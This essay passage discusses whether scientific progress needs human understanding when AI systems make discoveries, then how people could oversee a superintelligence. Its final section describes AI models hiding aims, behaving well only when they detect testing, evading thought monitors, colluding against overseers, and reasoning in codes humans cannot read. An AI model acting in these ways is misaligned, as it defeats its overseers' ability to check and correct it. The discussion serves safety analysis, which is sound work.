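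*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions* (2025) describes tests that altered inputs in this general way for co-folding programs, which predict the shape of a protein together with that of a molecule attached to it. According to *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026), a review of the field, the researchers concluded that current programs mostly interpolate between cases like those they were trained on and have not learned physics that carries over to new ones. The review also lists work in which AlphaFold and a similar program, ESMFold, predicted unchanged shapes for altered proteins when this made no physical sense. The programs' confidence scores did not always reflect these errors.

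These results mean that AlphaFold's record with ordinary proteins is weak evidence of how well it handles altered or newly invented ones, though they do not make it unreliable for ordinary proteins. Altered and new proteins matter a great deal to drug designers, and theories that people understand can still help with them. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* describes an analysis of 3,766 artificial proteins designed to attach to particular targets. Physics-based calculations helped identify which ones actually attached, improving on the prediction programs' confidence scores alone.

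### Predicting orbits without gravity

Nobody has a complete theory of proteins to compare with what a program has learned. Planetary orbits make a cleaner test, because physicists already know the law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, on ten million sequences of positions. The transformer then predicted positions in solar systems it had not been trained on, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

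The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. They used another program to search for the formula that best matched the network's predictions. For five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, all of them nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on the distance. When they trained a model directly on the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time, so the search did not cause the failure.

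Vafa and colleagues think the network had learned many separate rules of thumb instead of one law. They found something similar in networks trained on records of Othello games, which nearly always suggested legal moves. When the researchers trained one of these networks further to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong but the legal moves right, so it had recovered only as much of the board as it needed for the task.

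People who used the orbit network would be in much the same position as the Babylonians with their eclipse table. They could predict where a planet would be next month, but would have no reason to trust the network's predictions for a spacecraft that fires its engine halfway through its flight, because the network had not been trained on anything like that. The Transmitter likewise says that the network could never send a rocket to the moon.

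This type of network can avoid the failure. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) got transformers to learn Newton's model by building in a few simple assumptions, such as that planets move smoothly and that only the recent past matters. When the network had access to many past positions, it relied on the overall shape of the orbit, as Kepler had done, and when it had only a few, it worked with forces, as Newton had. It would therefore be wrong to infer from a fairly small network's failure that a superintelligence could not discover laws.

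But these researchers knew which law they were looking for, so they could tell when a network had not learned it. The network that had not learned the law of gravity still made almost perfect predictions. In a subject where nobody knows the law, people would see only the accurate predictions.

### When use without understanding is safe

In *After science*, Evans and Duede argue that people's ability to control nature is beginning to outpace their understanding of it. The biologist Carl Woese warned in 2004 against "changing the living world without trying to understand it" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Silicon Illusion*). His warning is sensible if it means only that people should try to understand what they change. Requiring a full explanation first would have denied surgical patients anaesthesia, which still isn't fully understood.

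Using something that nobody understands is reasonably safe if people have tested it many times in independent ways, if they use it in circumstances like those of the tests, and if its failures do little harm and are easy to see. The wheel experiment met all three conditions, since participants could try many arrangements on the same track and knew within a minute whether each one was worse than the last. All three are harder to meet when a use is rare or irreversible.

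It takes many successes to show that failures are rare. If each use fails with probability p and the uses are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So after 3,000 successes and no failures, people can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. To have the same confidence that it is below one in a million, they would need about three million successes. If chloroform killed one patient in 3,000, a surgeon who had used it 1,000 times had about a 72 per cent chance of never having seen it kill a patient.

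The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. AlphaFold's 200 million predictions all come from one program and one body of data, so a mistake in how the program treats some type of protein could appear in thousands of them. Something that people use only once a decade will never build up a long record. If a use cannot be undone, such as releasing an engineered organism that spreads by itself, there may be only one full test.

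It is also hard to be sure that new conditions are like the old ones. No two patients are the same, but most of the differences don't matter. A doctor who knows how the kidneys handle lithium can see that a low-salt diet matters and new glasses don't. Someone who has only a list of past successes can't tell from it which differences matter. This is harder still in rare situations, which tend to be unusual in several ways at once. Widespread use can also change the conditions. An antibiotic that did well in trials can stop working after millions of people have taken it and the bacteria have become resistant.

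Failures may also be harmful and hard to see. A German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and it seemed very safe because even large overdoses rarely killed anyone. By the time doctors linked it to birth defects in 1961, it had harmed thousands of children. The women who took it had usually felt fine, and the damage became visible only when their babies were born. A treatment that caused harm after 40 years would be much harder to catch.

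People can sometimes get round these problems by starting small, such as by trying a new crop on an island before planting it everywhere, or by stopping a treatment at the first sign of trouble. But some dangers do not appear on a small scale. In 1942, physicists planning the first atomic bomb wondered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They could not find out by trying it. Hans Bethe calculated that the hot air would lose energy faster than nuclear reactions could produce it, so the fire would not spread. He could do this because he understood the reactions, and his colleagues could check his reasoning. If a machine had given the same answer without reasons anyone could follow, they could have judged it only by the machine's past record, and no earlier explosion had been nearly hot enough to test its predictions.

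## Whether scientific progress requires human understanding

If doctors cure patients with a drug that nobody understands, the patients are better off. It is harder to say whether science has advanced, because philosophers disagree about what scientific progress is. They have proposed four main accounts.

The philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto holds that science progresses when its theories get closer to the truth. A theory can do this and still be false. Kepler's ellipses describe planetary orbits better than circles do, but no planet follows an exact ellipse, because the planets pull on one another. Getting closer to the truth also means covering more of it, so scientists could not make much progress by sticking to safe and trivial claims.

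Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan thought progress does not require truth. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that later theories are better than earlier ones at solving puzzles, but that we need not see them as approaching the truth. Laudan judged a theory by the problems it solves, giving important ones more weight, and counted difficulties such as contradictions with other accepted theories against it.

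Alexander Bird argued in 2007 that science progresses by accumulating knowledge, so true beliefs are not enough. He imagines a community that forms its beliefs by a worthless method, such as astrology, and happens to be right every time. Then someone exposes the method, and the community gives up the beliefs. If progress just meant getting closer to the truth, the community would have been progressing until then and would now be going backwards. Bird thinks this is wrong, because the community never had good grounds for its beliefs.

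Finnur Dellsén argued in 2016 that science progresses when people understand more, meaning they grasp how to correctly explain or predict more of the world. One of his examples is Albert Einstein's 1905 explanation of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. Einstein proposed that molecules were hitting the particles. Some scientists still doubted that molecules existed, and Einstein himself was unsure whether the motion he had described was Brownian motion, so arguably nobody yet knew that he was right. Dellsén thinks science made progress in 1905, before experiments confirmed the explanation.

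### The oracle

Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but gives no reasons. Suppose people ask it for a vaccine against a new virus, give the vaccine to everyone and never find out why it works.

On Niiniluoto's account, science has moved closer to the truth, because scientists now accept one more true claim, that this vaccine prevents this disease. The step is small, since the claim covers only one vaccine, but people could ask the oracle a billion questions, and the steps would add up.

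Laudan could agree that people have solved an important problem, though not the further problem of why the vaccine works. Kuhn would probably be less willing to agree, because he thought that a puzzle has rules about how people may reach the solution, as well as about what counts as one. Copying the answers to a crossword from the next day's newspaper, for example, does not count as solving it.

On Bird's account, progress depends on people's grounds for trusting the oracle. They would have no reason to believe its first answer. Once it had been right thousands of times, they could gain knowledge by asking it, as patients do by asking a good doctor, and each new answer would be progress.

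On Dellsén's account, the vaccine represents very little scientific progress. People who must return to the oracle for every new virus have not grasped how to explain anything, and can predict almost nothing by themselves. They would gain more if the oracle gave them a general formula, because Dellsén's definition covers prediction as well as explanation. For the same reason, he could count the Babylonians' eclipse table as some progress.

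Heidari and Mohseni agree with Dellsén. They call a result a verified finding if people have checked it by methods the scientific community accepts, and an understood finding if members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. They regard a verified finding as only potential progress until somebody understands it.

The oracle example does not show which account is right. Most people will feel that a world relying on the oracle lacks something. Dellsén can explain this by saying that its science has almost stopped, while Bird can say that its science is advancing quickly but people also want to understand the results. Both would agree that knowledge is growing in this world and understanding is not. They disagree about whether science is for knowledge or understanding, and anyone who pays for research has to take a view on that, however they define progress.

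### When only a machine understands

The oracle might not understand anything. Suppose instead that a superintelligence designs the vaccine and understands the immune system far better than any doctor, but cannot explain its theory to people. Very little has changed for them, because they still have a vaccine and no explanation. But if the machine's theory is part of science, science has made great progress on all four accounts.

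In *Scientific progress: By-whom or for-whom?* (2023), Dellsén points out that philosophers usually look for progress in the minds of the scientists who make it. He argues that they should instead ask whether new information puts the people who use science, including those outside it, in a position to improve their own grasp of the world.

The machine's understanding counts if we look at those who make the discoveries and it is one of them. But if we look at those who use the information, and they are all people, a theory that no human could ever learn does not improve anyone's understanding. A theory that people could learn in a few years might count as progress as soon as the machine publishes it, since Dellsén requires only a potential improvement. On this view, whether science needs human understanding depends partly on whether machines will understand what humans cannot. If Deutsch is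 right that people can understand anything that has an explanation, every new explanation that a machine publishes in a form people can learn from is progress for them. If there are things people cannot understand, a machine's explanations of those things are not progress for people.

Heidari and Mohseni consider the objection that AI systems could join the scientific community, so that their understanding would be part of the community's. They reply that science serves human ends, and that understanding serves those ends only when humans have it. They also doubt that current systems qualify as members, because nobody can sanction an AI system as they would a colleague, and it has no reputation to lose. But they admit that communities decide who belongs and have changed their minds before, and they say their conclusion does not depend on excluding machines.

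The reply about human ends is only partly right. One human end is to avoid dying of the virus, and the machine's understanding serves that well without anyone sharing it. Other ends, such as satisfying our curiosity or deciding for ourselves what to do with a discovery, require people to understand. So Heidari and Mohseni have good reason not to treat a machine's understanding as a full substitute for ours, but they have not shown that it is useless to us.

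### Understanding as an end and as a means

People who think science needs human understanding may mean that understanding is part of what progress is, so a science without it has failed even if it produces everything else people want. Or they may mean that people have to understand existing results to make new discoveries. The second claim could turn out to be false without affecting the first.

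In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, argued in a joint letter that understanding is both the main goal of mathematics and a source of new ideas. Terence Tao posted the letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, on his blog. It came three days after OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, the medallists described solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. They also warned that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could "destroy fertile ground" where new ideas grow.

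Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed with much of the letter but would not sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so, to those who mainly want to understand and value problems because they help with that. He thinks having both has been good for mathematics, and he does not want to tell the problem-solvers, himself included, that their attitude is wrong.

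Gowers's own research shows how the two claims differ. His group at Cambridge has been trying to get computers to prove interesting theorems by first working out how people do it. Language models then learned to prove such theorems without any of the group's insights. Building machines that find proofs did not require understanding how people find them, so the group lost one of its main motives. He still thinks the work is interesting and valuable for its own sake.

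### How understanding leads to discoveries

For most of the history of science, though, understanding did help people discover more, partly because it compresses results. A student who understands Newton's law of gravity does not need separate rules for falling apples, tides and the orbits of moons. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) treat such compression as the mark of the deepest advances in physics. James Clerk Maxwell, for example, first reached his theory of electromagnetism with the help of an imaginary mechanism of whirling vortices. Physicists later dropped the vortices and kept the equations, which describe a huge range of phenomena in a few lines.

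Mathematicians compress results by finding the right definitions. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) describes what can happen when nobody does this. The company Math Inc used AI to write a Lean version, some 200,000 lines long, of Maryna Viazovska's proofs about packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. The Lean community was unhappy with it, partly because volunteers had been working on the same proofs for years. Its members also objected that the code proved the theorems without breaking them into general, well-defined pieces that other people could use in their own proofs. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician who works with Lean, calls this missing step canonization.

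An idea that people understand may also turn out to apply somewhere else. When Descartes saw that equations could describe shapes, many old problems in geometry became routine. In the 1970s John McKay noticed that 196,883, a number from the study of a vast collection of symmetries called the Monster, is one less than 196,884, a number from the apparently unrelated theory of modular functions. This led others to conjecture a connection between the two subjects, which Richard Borcherds later proved.

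Finally, trying to understand something suggests new questions. When Gowers was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the case that two cubes never add up to another cube. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125) to see why none of them was a cube. Here they are, followed by the differences between the differences, and so on:

7, 19, 37, 61

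12, 18, 24

6, 6

The last row is constant. He tried other powers and found that the differences of nth powers always end in a row of n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. He never proved the theorem, but he understood polynomials much better when he studied them at school. If an oracle had told him that Fermat was right, he would have had no reason to look at the differences.

Shalyt and colleagues worry that physics could lose this source of questions. A theory with explicit principles can run into a contradiction that forces physicists to rethink it. If a neural network makes a wrong prediction, engineers can train it further, but they have no principle to reconsider. Shalyt and colleagues think that AI may therefore become extremely good at prediction and still struggle to produce a serious theory of quantum gravity.

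All this supports the view that discovery needs understanding. But a machine that understood its results could also compress them, apply them elsewhere and ask new questions. It might be better than people at spotting connections. Bessis points out that a mathematician typically reads a few hundred papers out of millions in a career, while language models can train on nearly all of them. He expects a great many discoveries to come from connecting ideas already in print.

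In April 2026, Bessis accepted that machines would probably surpass people at every part of mathematics one day, including canonization, but he thought their ability to canonize was still barely above zero. By the end of November, Claude had cut the Riemann proof to less than a hundredth of its length. Shortening a proof is a step toward definitions that other mathematicians can reuse, though it doesn't by itself provide them. Human understanding is therefore a means to discovery only while people can do something that machines can't, and a superintelligence would leave little of that role to people.

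### The case against requiring human understanding

In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz (2022) argues that the wish to understand machines in human terms is short-sighted. His main example is the top quark, an unstable particle that physicists identify from what it decays into. The traditional method is to look for signs that people can interpret, such as evidence of another particle, the W boson. Neural networks that learn from simulated data do significantly better. Researchers can extract a few meaningful quantities from a network, but the full network always does better than those quantities alone. Schwartz thinks this advantage is the whole reason to use the network, and he expects it to grow.

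Schwartz also suspects that some of what physicists value most only helps human minds. Electromagnetic fields behave the same way whether or not anyone knows about relativity, but the symmetries of relativity make them simpler for us to understand. A machine may need symmetries less, and it may use more powerful concepts that people can never grasp. Schwartz disputes the old idea that you don't understand something unless you can explain it to a child. He says that a child and a Nobel laureate have the same mental capacity on the scale of evolution, and that nobody expects us to teach calculus to a cat.

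The top-quark example is good evidence that people may have to give up some accuracy if they insist on an explanation they can follow. It doesn't show that the network understands quarks better than physicists do, because a network can predict well without having learned the underlying law. Schwartz's conclusion would also put a physicist in an odd position. He looks forward to reading papers by AI whose quality passes beyond his own "cognitive horizon", but then he could admire their results without being able to tell a brilliant argument from a bad one.

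Shalyt and colleagues want AI to produce theories that people can understand, but they also suggest, as a provocation rather than a forecast, that machines might invent new kinds of mathematics that they could share with one another but not explain to us. Trying to understand that mathematics might then only slow progress. There are already hints of this. AI systems that cooperate on a task sometimes drift from ordinary language into their own code, and some language models have begun to reason in strings of numbers instead of words. But neither example involves a discovery that people could not understand.

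The delay could be large even for results that people can understand. Assuming an expert needs a month to understand each of the 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's October release, the whole set would take about 60 person-years. A hundred experts could finish in a little over seven months, but if another 722 manuscripts arrived every month, keeping up would take 722 experts working full time. Heidari and Mohseni do not expect people to understand everything, and would start with the findings that would do the most harm if they failed and those that many other findings depend on.

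In medicine, delay can cause deaths. Suppose a machine finds a drug that would save 10,000 people a year. If doctors insisted on understanding how it worked before prescribing it, and this took five years, 50,000 people would die whom the drug would have saved.

Heidari and Mohseni answer that doctors need not wait. Their principle covers what scientists record as understood, not what doctors may prescribe. If a drug works in clinical trials, patients can have it while researchers try to find out why, and scientists should record that nobody understands it yet. Heidari and Mohseni add that people are less able to anticipate and correct the effects of such a drug. In an emergency, they would even let researchers hand the whole investigation to an AI and leave the explanation for later, but only if the stakes were exceptional, the people affected or their representatives agreed democratically,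 and the researchers said openly what they had done.

This answers the point about the 50,000 deaths, but not the whole objection. Heidari and Mohseni admit that researchers who spend five years explaining a drug that already works are not looking for the next one. The explanation may save lives too, as it did when doctors learned why some anaesthetics made patients overheat. But if machines could reliably predict such dangers, that benefit would shrink, and the strongest remaining reason to fund the explanation would be that people want to understand and to decide for themselves. That would be hard to justify to patients waiting for the next drug. In medicine, the case for human understanding depends heavily on how far people can trust the machines.

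### What mathematicians produce

Pure mathematics is different because few people will die if a theorem arrives ten years late. The strongest statements that understanding is the goal come from this field. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston wrote that what mathematicians accomplish is to "advance human understanding of mathematics", which Boston Review calls the classic formulation of the view. He thought the argument over Appel and Haken's computer proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness, and that mathematicians wanted to understand a proof as well as know that the theorem was true.

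Early in his career, Thurston quickly proved a series of important results about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it because they thought he would soon leave little to discover, though Thurston believed there was still plenty. He partly blamed his own papers, which gave the proofs but did little to explain how he thought. When he moved to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching people to think as he did, and many of them later proved theorems of their own.

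This is one man's account of his own field, but it supports the medallists' warning. Thurston understood his theorems and could answer questions about them, yet people still left the field. A machine that produced theorems much faster, with proofs that nobody could follow, might drive people out of many fields at once. That would harm human mathematics even if the machine went on making discoveries.

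Bessis explains that theorems used to be a good measure of progress because solving a famous problem almost always required a new idea that others could then use. So it worked for mathematicians to give the best jobs to people who proved hard theorems rather than to people who found good definitions. A machine may be able to solve a famous problem without producing such an idea. Bessis calls unintelligible mathematics "literally meaningless" and concludes that an unintelligible proof adds nothing to mathematics even if it is correct.

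That goes too far, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would turn every result that assumes it into a theorem, whether or not anyone could follow the proof. People understand what those theorems mean and could use them in their own work. Bessis himself concedes that unintelligible proofs may have considerable value, and predicts that formal mathematics will split into a library people understand and a second one he calls "Mathslop". His point is better as a claim about methods, because people can learn from an unintelligible proof that a theorem is true, but not how to prove other theorems.

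The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) set out similar values three months before the medallists' letter. It was written by a group of mathematicians and other scholars and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. It says that mathematics produces "understanding, clarity, and judgment" among mathematicians as well as a body of results, and that people need this expertise to use mathematics well and to ask good new questions. It also asks mathematicians to consider, when choosing their tools, whether protecting such values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". In mathematics, protecting them will often be worth a delay, because the delay usually does little harm.

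Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks these objections will become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbols and then to computer-assisted proofs. They also accepted the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills thousands of pages, too many for any one person to absorb fully. He expects that it may take many mathematicians working together to interpret what AI produces.

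Nguyen is right that people need not understand a machine's proof the way they understand Euclid's. But his examples all involve some human understanding, even when it is spread across many people. The medallists worry that machines will produce results faster than any group of people can interpret them, and past changes in mathematical style do little to answer that. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, since Nguyen's employer sells AI and mathematicians could lose their careers if machines make theorems easy to prove. Their arguments still have to be judged on their merits, and the mathematicians can fairly say that Thurston held the same view decades before any machine threatened their jobs.

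### Science after the metahumans

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang imagined the end of human discovery in a very short story that *Nature* published in 2000, later reprinted as *The Evolution of Human Science*. It is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. Metahumans, whose intelligence far exceeds ours, now make all the discoveries. They share their findings directly from mind to mind and publish, at best, rough translations for ordinary people. Human scientists spend their time interpreting these publications and taking apart metahuman inventions to see how they work.

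The fictional editor argues that this work is worthwhile because it adds to human knowledge, just as original research did. He adds that people may notice uses for a discovery that metahumans would overlook because they do not share our concerns. Dellsén could agree with him. If progress means that the users of science come to understand more, a human who works out how a metahuman device functions has made progress for people, even though its inventors already knew. If only discoveries that are new to everyone count, human scientists in the story make very little progress.

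Much of what they do would look familiar to a scientist today. Biologists take apart cells they did not design, which come with no explanation. Someone who studies a metahuman device in the same way still has to guess how it works, test the guess and persuade sceptical colleagues. A scientist would have to do the same with a machine's theory if the machine could not explain it. If the machine could explain it well, she would work more like a student and could still understand why something is so. But she would rarely be the first to know, and the machine might also choose which questions to study.

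Some people would lose interest in science on those terms. Others would carry on, much as people still go to the gym although machines are far stronger, a comparison Bessis makes. There would also be a practical reason to continue. Heidari and Mohseni point out that understanding does not last unless each generation passes it on, and some research skills are impossible to write down in full. If two or three generations stopped doing science because machines did it better, their grandchildren might be unable to follow even the old human theories without a machine to teach them.

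## What the gap would mean for human control

Suppose a superintelligence proposes to end a long drought by spraying particles into the clouds over an ocean. It gives the government a complete list of aircraft, flights and chemicals. Scientists can confirm that the aircraft can fly the routes and that factories can make the chemicals, but none of them can predict what the weather would be like ten years after the spraying. Ministers have the authority to refuse the plan, but they cannot tell from it what would happen if they approved it.

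If the machine makes a mistake or pursues a goal its makers never intended, people may not notice until the harm is done.

### Plans whose effects people cannot foresee

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent uncontainable if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind, and so cannot predict precisely what it can and cannot do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the setting. A novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but she knows it won't knock the pieces over. In noughts and crosses she can consider every possibility, so even a perfect player can't surprise her.

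In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent also knows facts that people don't, and uses them in strategies that people would not recognise in advance as successful. Yudkowsky's example is someone in the eleventh century who wants a cooler house. She would understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces. But if she saw a sketch of an air conditioner, without a demonstration or explanation, she would not realise that it could cool her house.

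If craftsmen of the time had received the parts and exact instructions, they could have bent each pipe, sealed in the fluid and checked every step, and the cold air would still have surprised them. They knew that a wet cloth cools as it dries, but not that a pump can make the same fluid repeatedly evaporate indoors and turn back into liquid outdoors, carrying heat out of the house.

Yudkowsky applied the idea to superintelligence in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect catastrophe. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.) His argument about human approval has roughly these steps:

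1. A superintelligence will consider options that people do not think of and use facts that they do not know.
2. So people cannot work out all the consequences of its plans by studying them.
3. It may have aims that its makers did not intend, and it can choose what to show them.
4. So a plan may look good to the people who approve it and still be disastrous for them.
5. So human approval in advance does not make its plans safe.

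The first step is almost true by definition. Anyone who could predict each move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well by making those moves herself. The second step also seems right, but people rarely need to know all the consequences of a plan. They build roads, for example, without foreseeing everything that will follow. The ministers mainly need to rule out a few terrible outcomes, and they can sometimes do that without following the plan, just as the novice can predict that she will lose without predicting any of the moves. Yudkowsky may be right that an AI must be "much weaker than humans in that domain" if people can fully understand all the effects of its actions in advance, but full understanding is too high a standard for deciding whether a plan is safe enough.

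The third step matters most, because a machine that wanted what people want could help them with a plan they could not foresee, as an excellent surgeon helps patients who could not follow the operation. The gap in understanding takes away one way of noticing that a plan is harmful, but does not itself make the plan harmful. The danger depends on how likely machines are to have the wrong aims and how well people can check their work by other means.

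Yudkowsky's best-known critic, Paul Christiano, largely agrees with him on the first of these points. Christiano, who works on how people can supervise AI, accepts in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, but he disagrees with Yudkowsky about the checking.

### Checking and finding

Christiano thinks that checking a solution is much easier than finding one in virtually every field of research and development. Arithmetic has some very clear examples. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is not prime by multiplying two numbers on a blackboard:

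193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

He reportedly said that finding the numbers had taken him three years of Sundays. Anyone in the audience could have checked the multiplication within an hour, without knowing how he had found them.

Machines could also help people with the checking. Jan Leike, who also researches AI supervision, points out in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are not very good at finding bugs in code. But if a second model identifies the faulty line and provides an input that makes the program fail, a person can much more easily judge whether the bug is real, without having to be as good a programmer as either model.

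Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, is much less optimistic. He says that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it thoroughly, it would usually turn out to be bad in some way he had not noticed but would have paid to fix. A badly placed desk or screen, for example, makes his neck sore only hours later, and he takes a while to work out why. Since buyers don't know what to look for, manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws. Wentworth expects the same to happen if people ask AI systems to do AI safety research. The work would pass every check people made but still be bad in ways they had not thought to check.

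Some replies to Wentworth's post point out that a buyer can tell whether a chair is comfortable much more easily than she can build one, so she is better off buying a flawed chair than making her own. This is true and supports Christiano's claim, which only compares the two tasks. But checking can be easier than building and still be too hard. If people would need a million years to devise a plan and could check it in a thousandth of the time, the check would take a thousand years. A bad plan from a superintelligence could also do far more harm than a bad chair.

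Another comment on the post explains why checking may look easier than it is. Cole's problem belongs to a class that computer scientists call NP, in which anyone given a correct solution can confirm it quickly. People who think a lot about such problems may conclude that checking is generally easier than finding, when they have only learned that this is true for problems with easily checked solutions. The point is fair, although Christiano's claim rests on practical experience in many fields and not just on this branch of mathematics.

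### When nobody can write down what to check

Cole's audience knew exactly what would count as success. Mathematicians usually know this, so a proof checker can certify millions of lines that nobody has read.

Someone shopping for a fridge is in a worse position, as the same comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* explains. She wants the fridge that is best by her own long-term values. Suppose an AI gives her what it claims is a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is the best. Even if every step follows, the proof must start from assumptions about what she values, and she doesn't understand her values well enough to tell whether those assumptions are right. This is the specification problem. Before people can check that something is good for them, someone has to define "good for them" in terms that a check can use.

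In practice, people work around the problem by listing specific requirements. A bank can ask for a proof that its software never pays out the same deposit twice. But the list may leave out something important. Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a family if they leaked. Around 1930, chemists led by Thomas Midgley introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to replace them. To show that the new gas was not poisonous and did not burn, Midgley breathed some in and blew out a candle with it. CFCs met every requirement anyone had thought to list. But in 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from the sun's ultraviolet rays.

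The eleventh-century householder could have checked her air conditioner by switching it on and feeling the cold air within a few minutes, without understanding how it worked. The example therefore supports Christiano on cooling the house. But if the machine contained CFCs, she could not have run any test to discover what they would do to the ozone layer. Midgley was not trying to deceive anyone, but a designer who was could look for a plan that met every listed requirement and caused harm the list didn't cover.

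Christiano is probably right that people can check much more than they could find in mathematics and many engineering tasks. Yudkowsky and Wentworth have the better argument on questions like whether a plan is safe for humanity. Wentworth adds that handing over the work is unsafe if there is even one property that people need for their survival and can't check. That standard is too strict if people can limit the plan instead, for example by trying it on one lake before an ocean, but it is right if the plan works only at full scale.

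### Getting a machine to report what it knows

People would have less need to foresee a plan's effects if they could ask the machine about them and rely on its answer. But people can train a machine to answer correctly only where they can recognise a correct answer.

Suppose a model runs a waterworks and uses thousands of sensors to detect contamination. Engineers train it to answer the question "Is the water safe?" by comparing its answers with their laboratory tests. One model might learn to report what it has detected, and another to predict what the laboratory will find. As long as the laboratory tests are accurate, both models give the same answers and get the same marks. They differ only when the sensors reveal a contaminant that the laboratory misses. The engineers most need a true answer in that case, but they have no way to check the one they get.

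Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, meaning what a model has worked out but does not report. A solution would have to work even when people can't tell a good answer from one that is only plausible. If the machine uses concepts that people lack, the machine would also have to answer in terms they can judge, such as "The water will make children ill", even if nobody could follow how it reached that conclusion. People need to understand the consequences they care about, but they can often do without the machine's theory.

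A second model can help by criticising the first one's answers, as in Leike's example. This works best when one clear case can expose a flaw. If the critic finds nothing, people learn less, because they don't know how hard any flaw would have been to find. Overseers can also read the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. This helps only while the models reason in human language and what they write reflects how they reach their answers. MIRI warns in its list that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts also favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect. People who want to rely on a detector therefore have a reason to keep it out of training.

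### Directing experts whom nobody understands

Human control arguably requires less understanding than all this suggests. Shareholders can direct drug companies without knowing any chemistry, and voters can dismiss governments without being able to run a ministry. Almost nobody can follow what theoretical physicists write, yet physicists do what their funders and governments permit, and even those who built the atomic bomb did not decide how to use it. People also reform markets and bureaucracies that no single person understands.

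Few air passengers, for example, know why a wing produces lift, but they are protected in many ways. An airline that crashes its aircraft loses customers. Aircraft types build up records over millions of flights. Investigators independent of the manufacturer examine accidents, and regulators can ground aircraft. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, governments around the world grounded the type for more than a year and a half.

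In some ways, a machine might be easier to direct than a human expert. Its developers can make a thousand copies and put each in a different situation, ask the same question in many ways and compare the answers, or examine its internal states, none of which an employer can do with an engineer. A superintelligence could be far cleverer than its owners and still do as they ask, in which case the gap in understanding would matter no more than the one between a patient and her surgeon.

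How far this reassures us depends on which of these protections would still work. Incentives work on people because we know roughly what they want. A surgeon fears disgrace, and most people want to avoid prison. Heidari and Mohseni observe that nobody can sanction an AI system as they would a colleague. Training gives developers much more influence over a machine than any salary gives an employer over a person, but it can reward only behaviour that the developers can observe and evaluate. Lawmakers can still give the company that owns the machine a good reason to be careful by fining it, but fines don't help the company foresee a plan's effects.

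A machine's good track record would be a good guide to how it will perform tasks that it repeats under similar conditions, and whose failures do little harm and are easy to see. It would be a much weaker guide to whether a plan that nobody has tried before will work. A good record can also mislead, as employers know, because an embezzler may be honest for years until he has access to enough money. A machine with hidden aims would have a similar reason to behave well if it could tell when its overseers were testing it, so its good behaviour in tests would be weaker evidence about what it would do with real power.

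People could ask one superintelligence to find fault with another's plan, but Yudkowsky doubts that this would work. In MIRI's list, he argues that superintelligences could reason about one another's code and make agreements that no human could verify or join, so 20 of them might end up cooperating with one another and not with us. There are no superintelligences to test this on, and the argument depends on abilities that they may not have. But rivals can fail as a check even if they don't cooperate. *The Industrialization of Research* warns that systems built on the same models and data share their blind spots, so one that checks another may only repeat its mistakes. Human experts had a similar problem before the financial crisis of 2008. Three large, competing rating agencies all gave top ratings to American mortgage securities that later collapsed, in part because none of the agencies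 had expected house prices to fall so far across the whole country.

Rival machines are still useful if a person can get them to make conflicting predictions about something she can observe. An eleventh-century judge could not have followed two engineers' argument about refrigerants. But if one had predicted that an air conditioner would blow cold air and the other that it would blow warm air, she could have checked by putting her hand in front of it.

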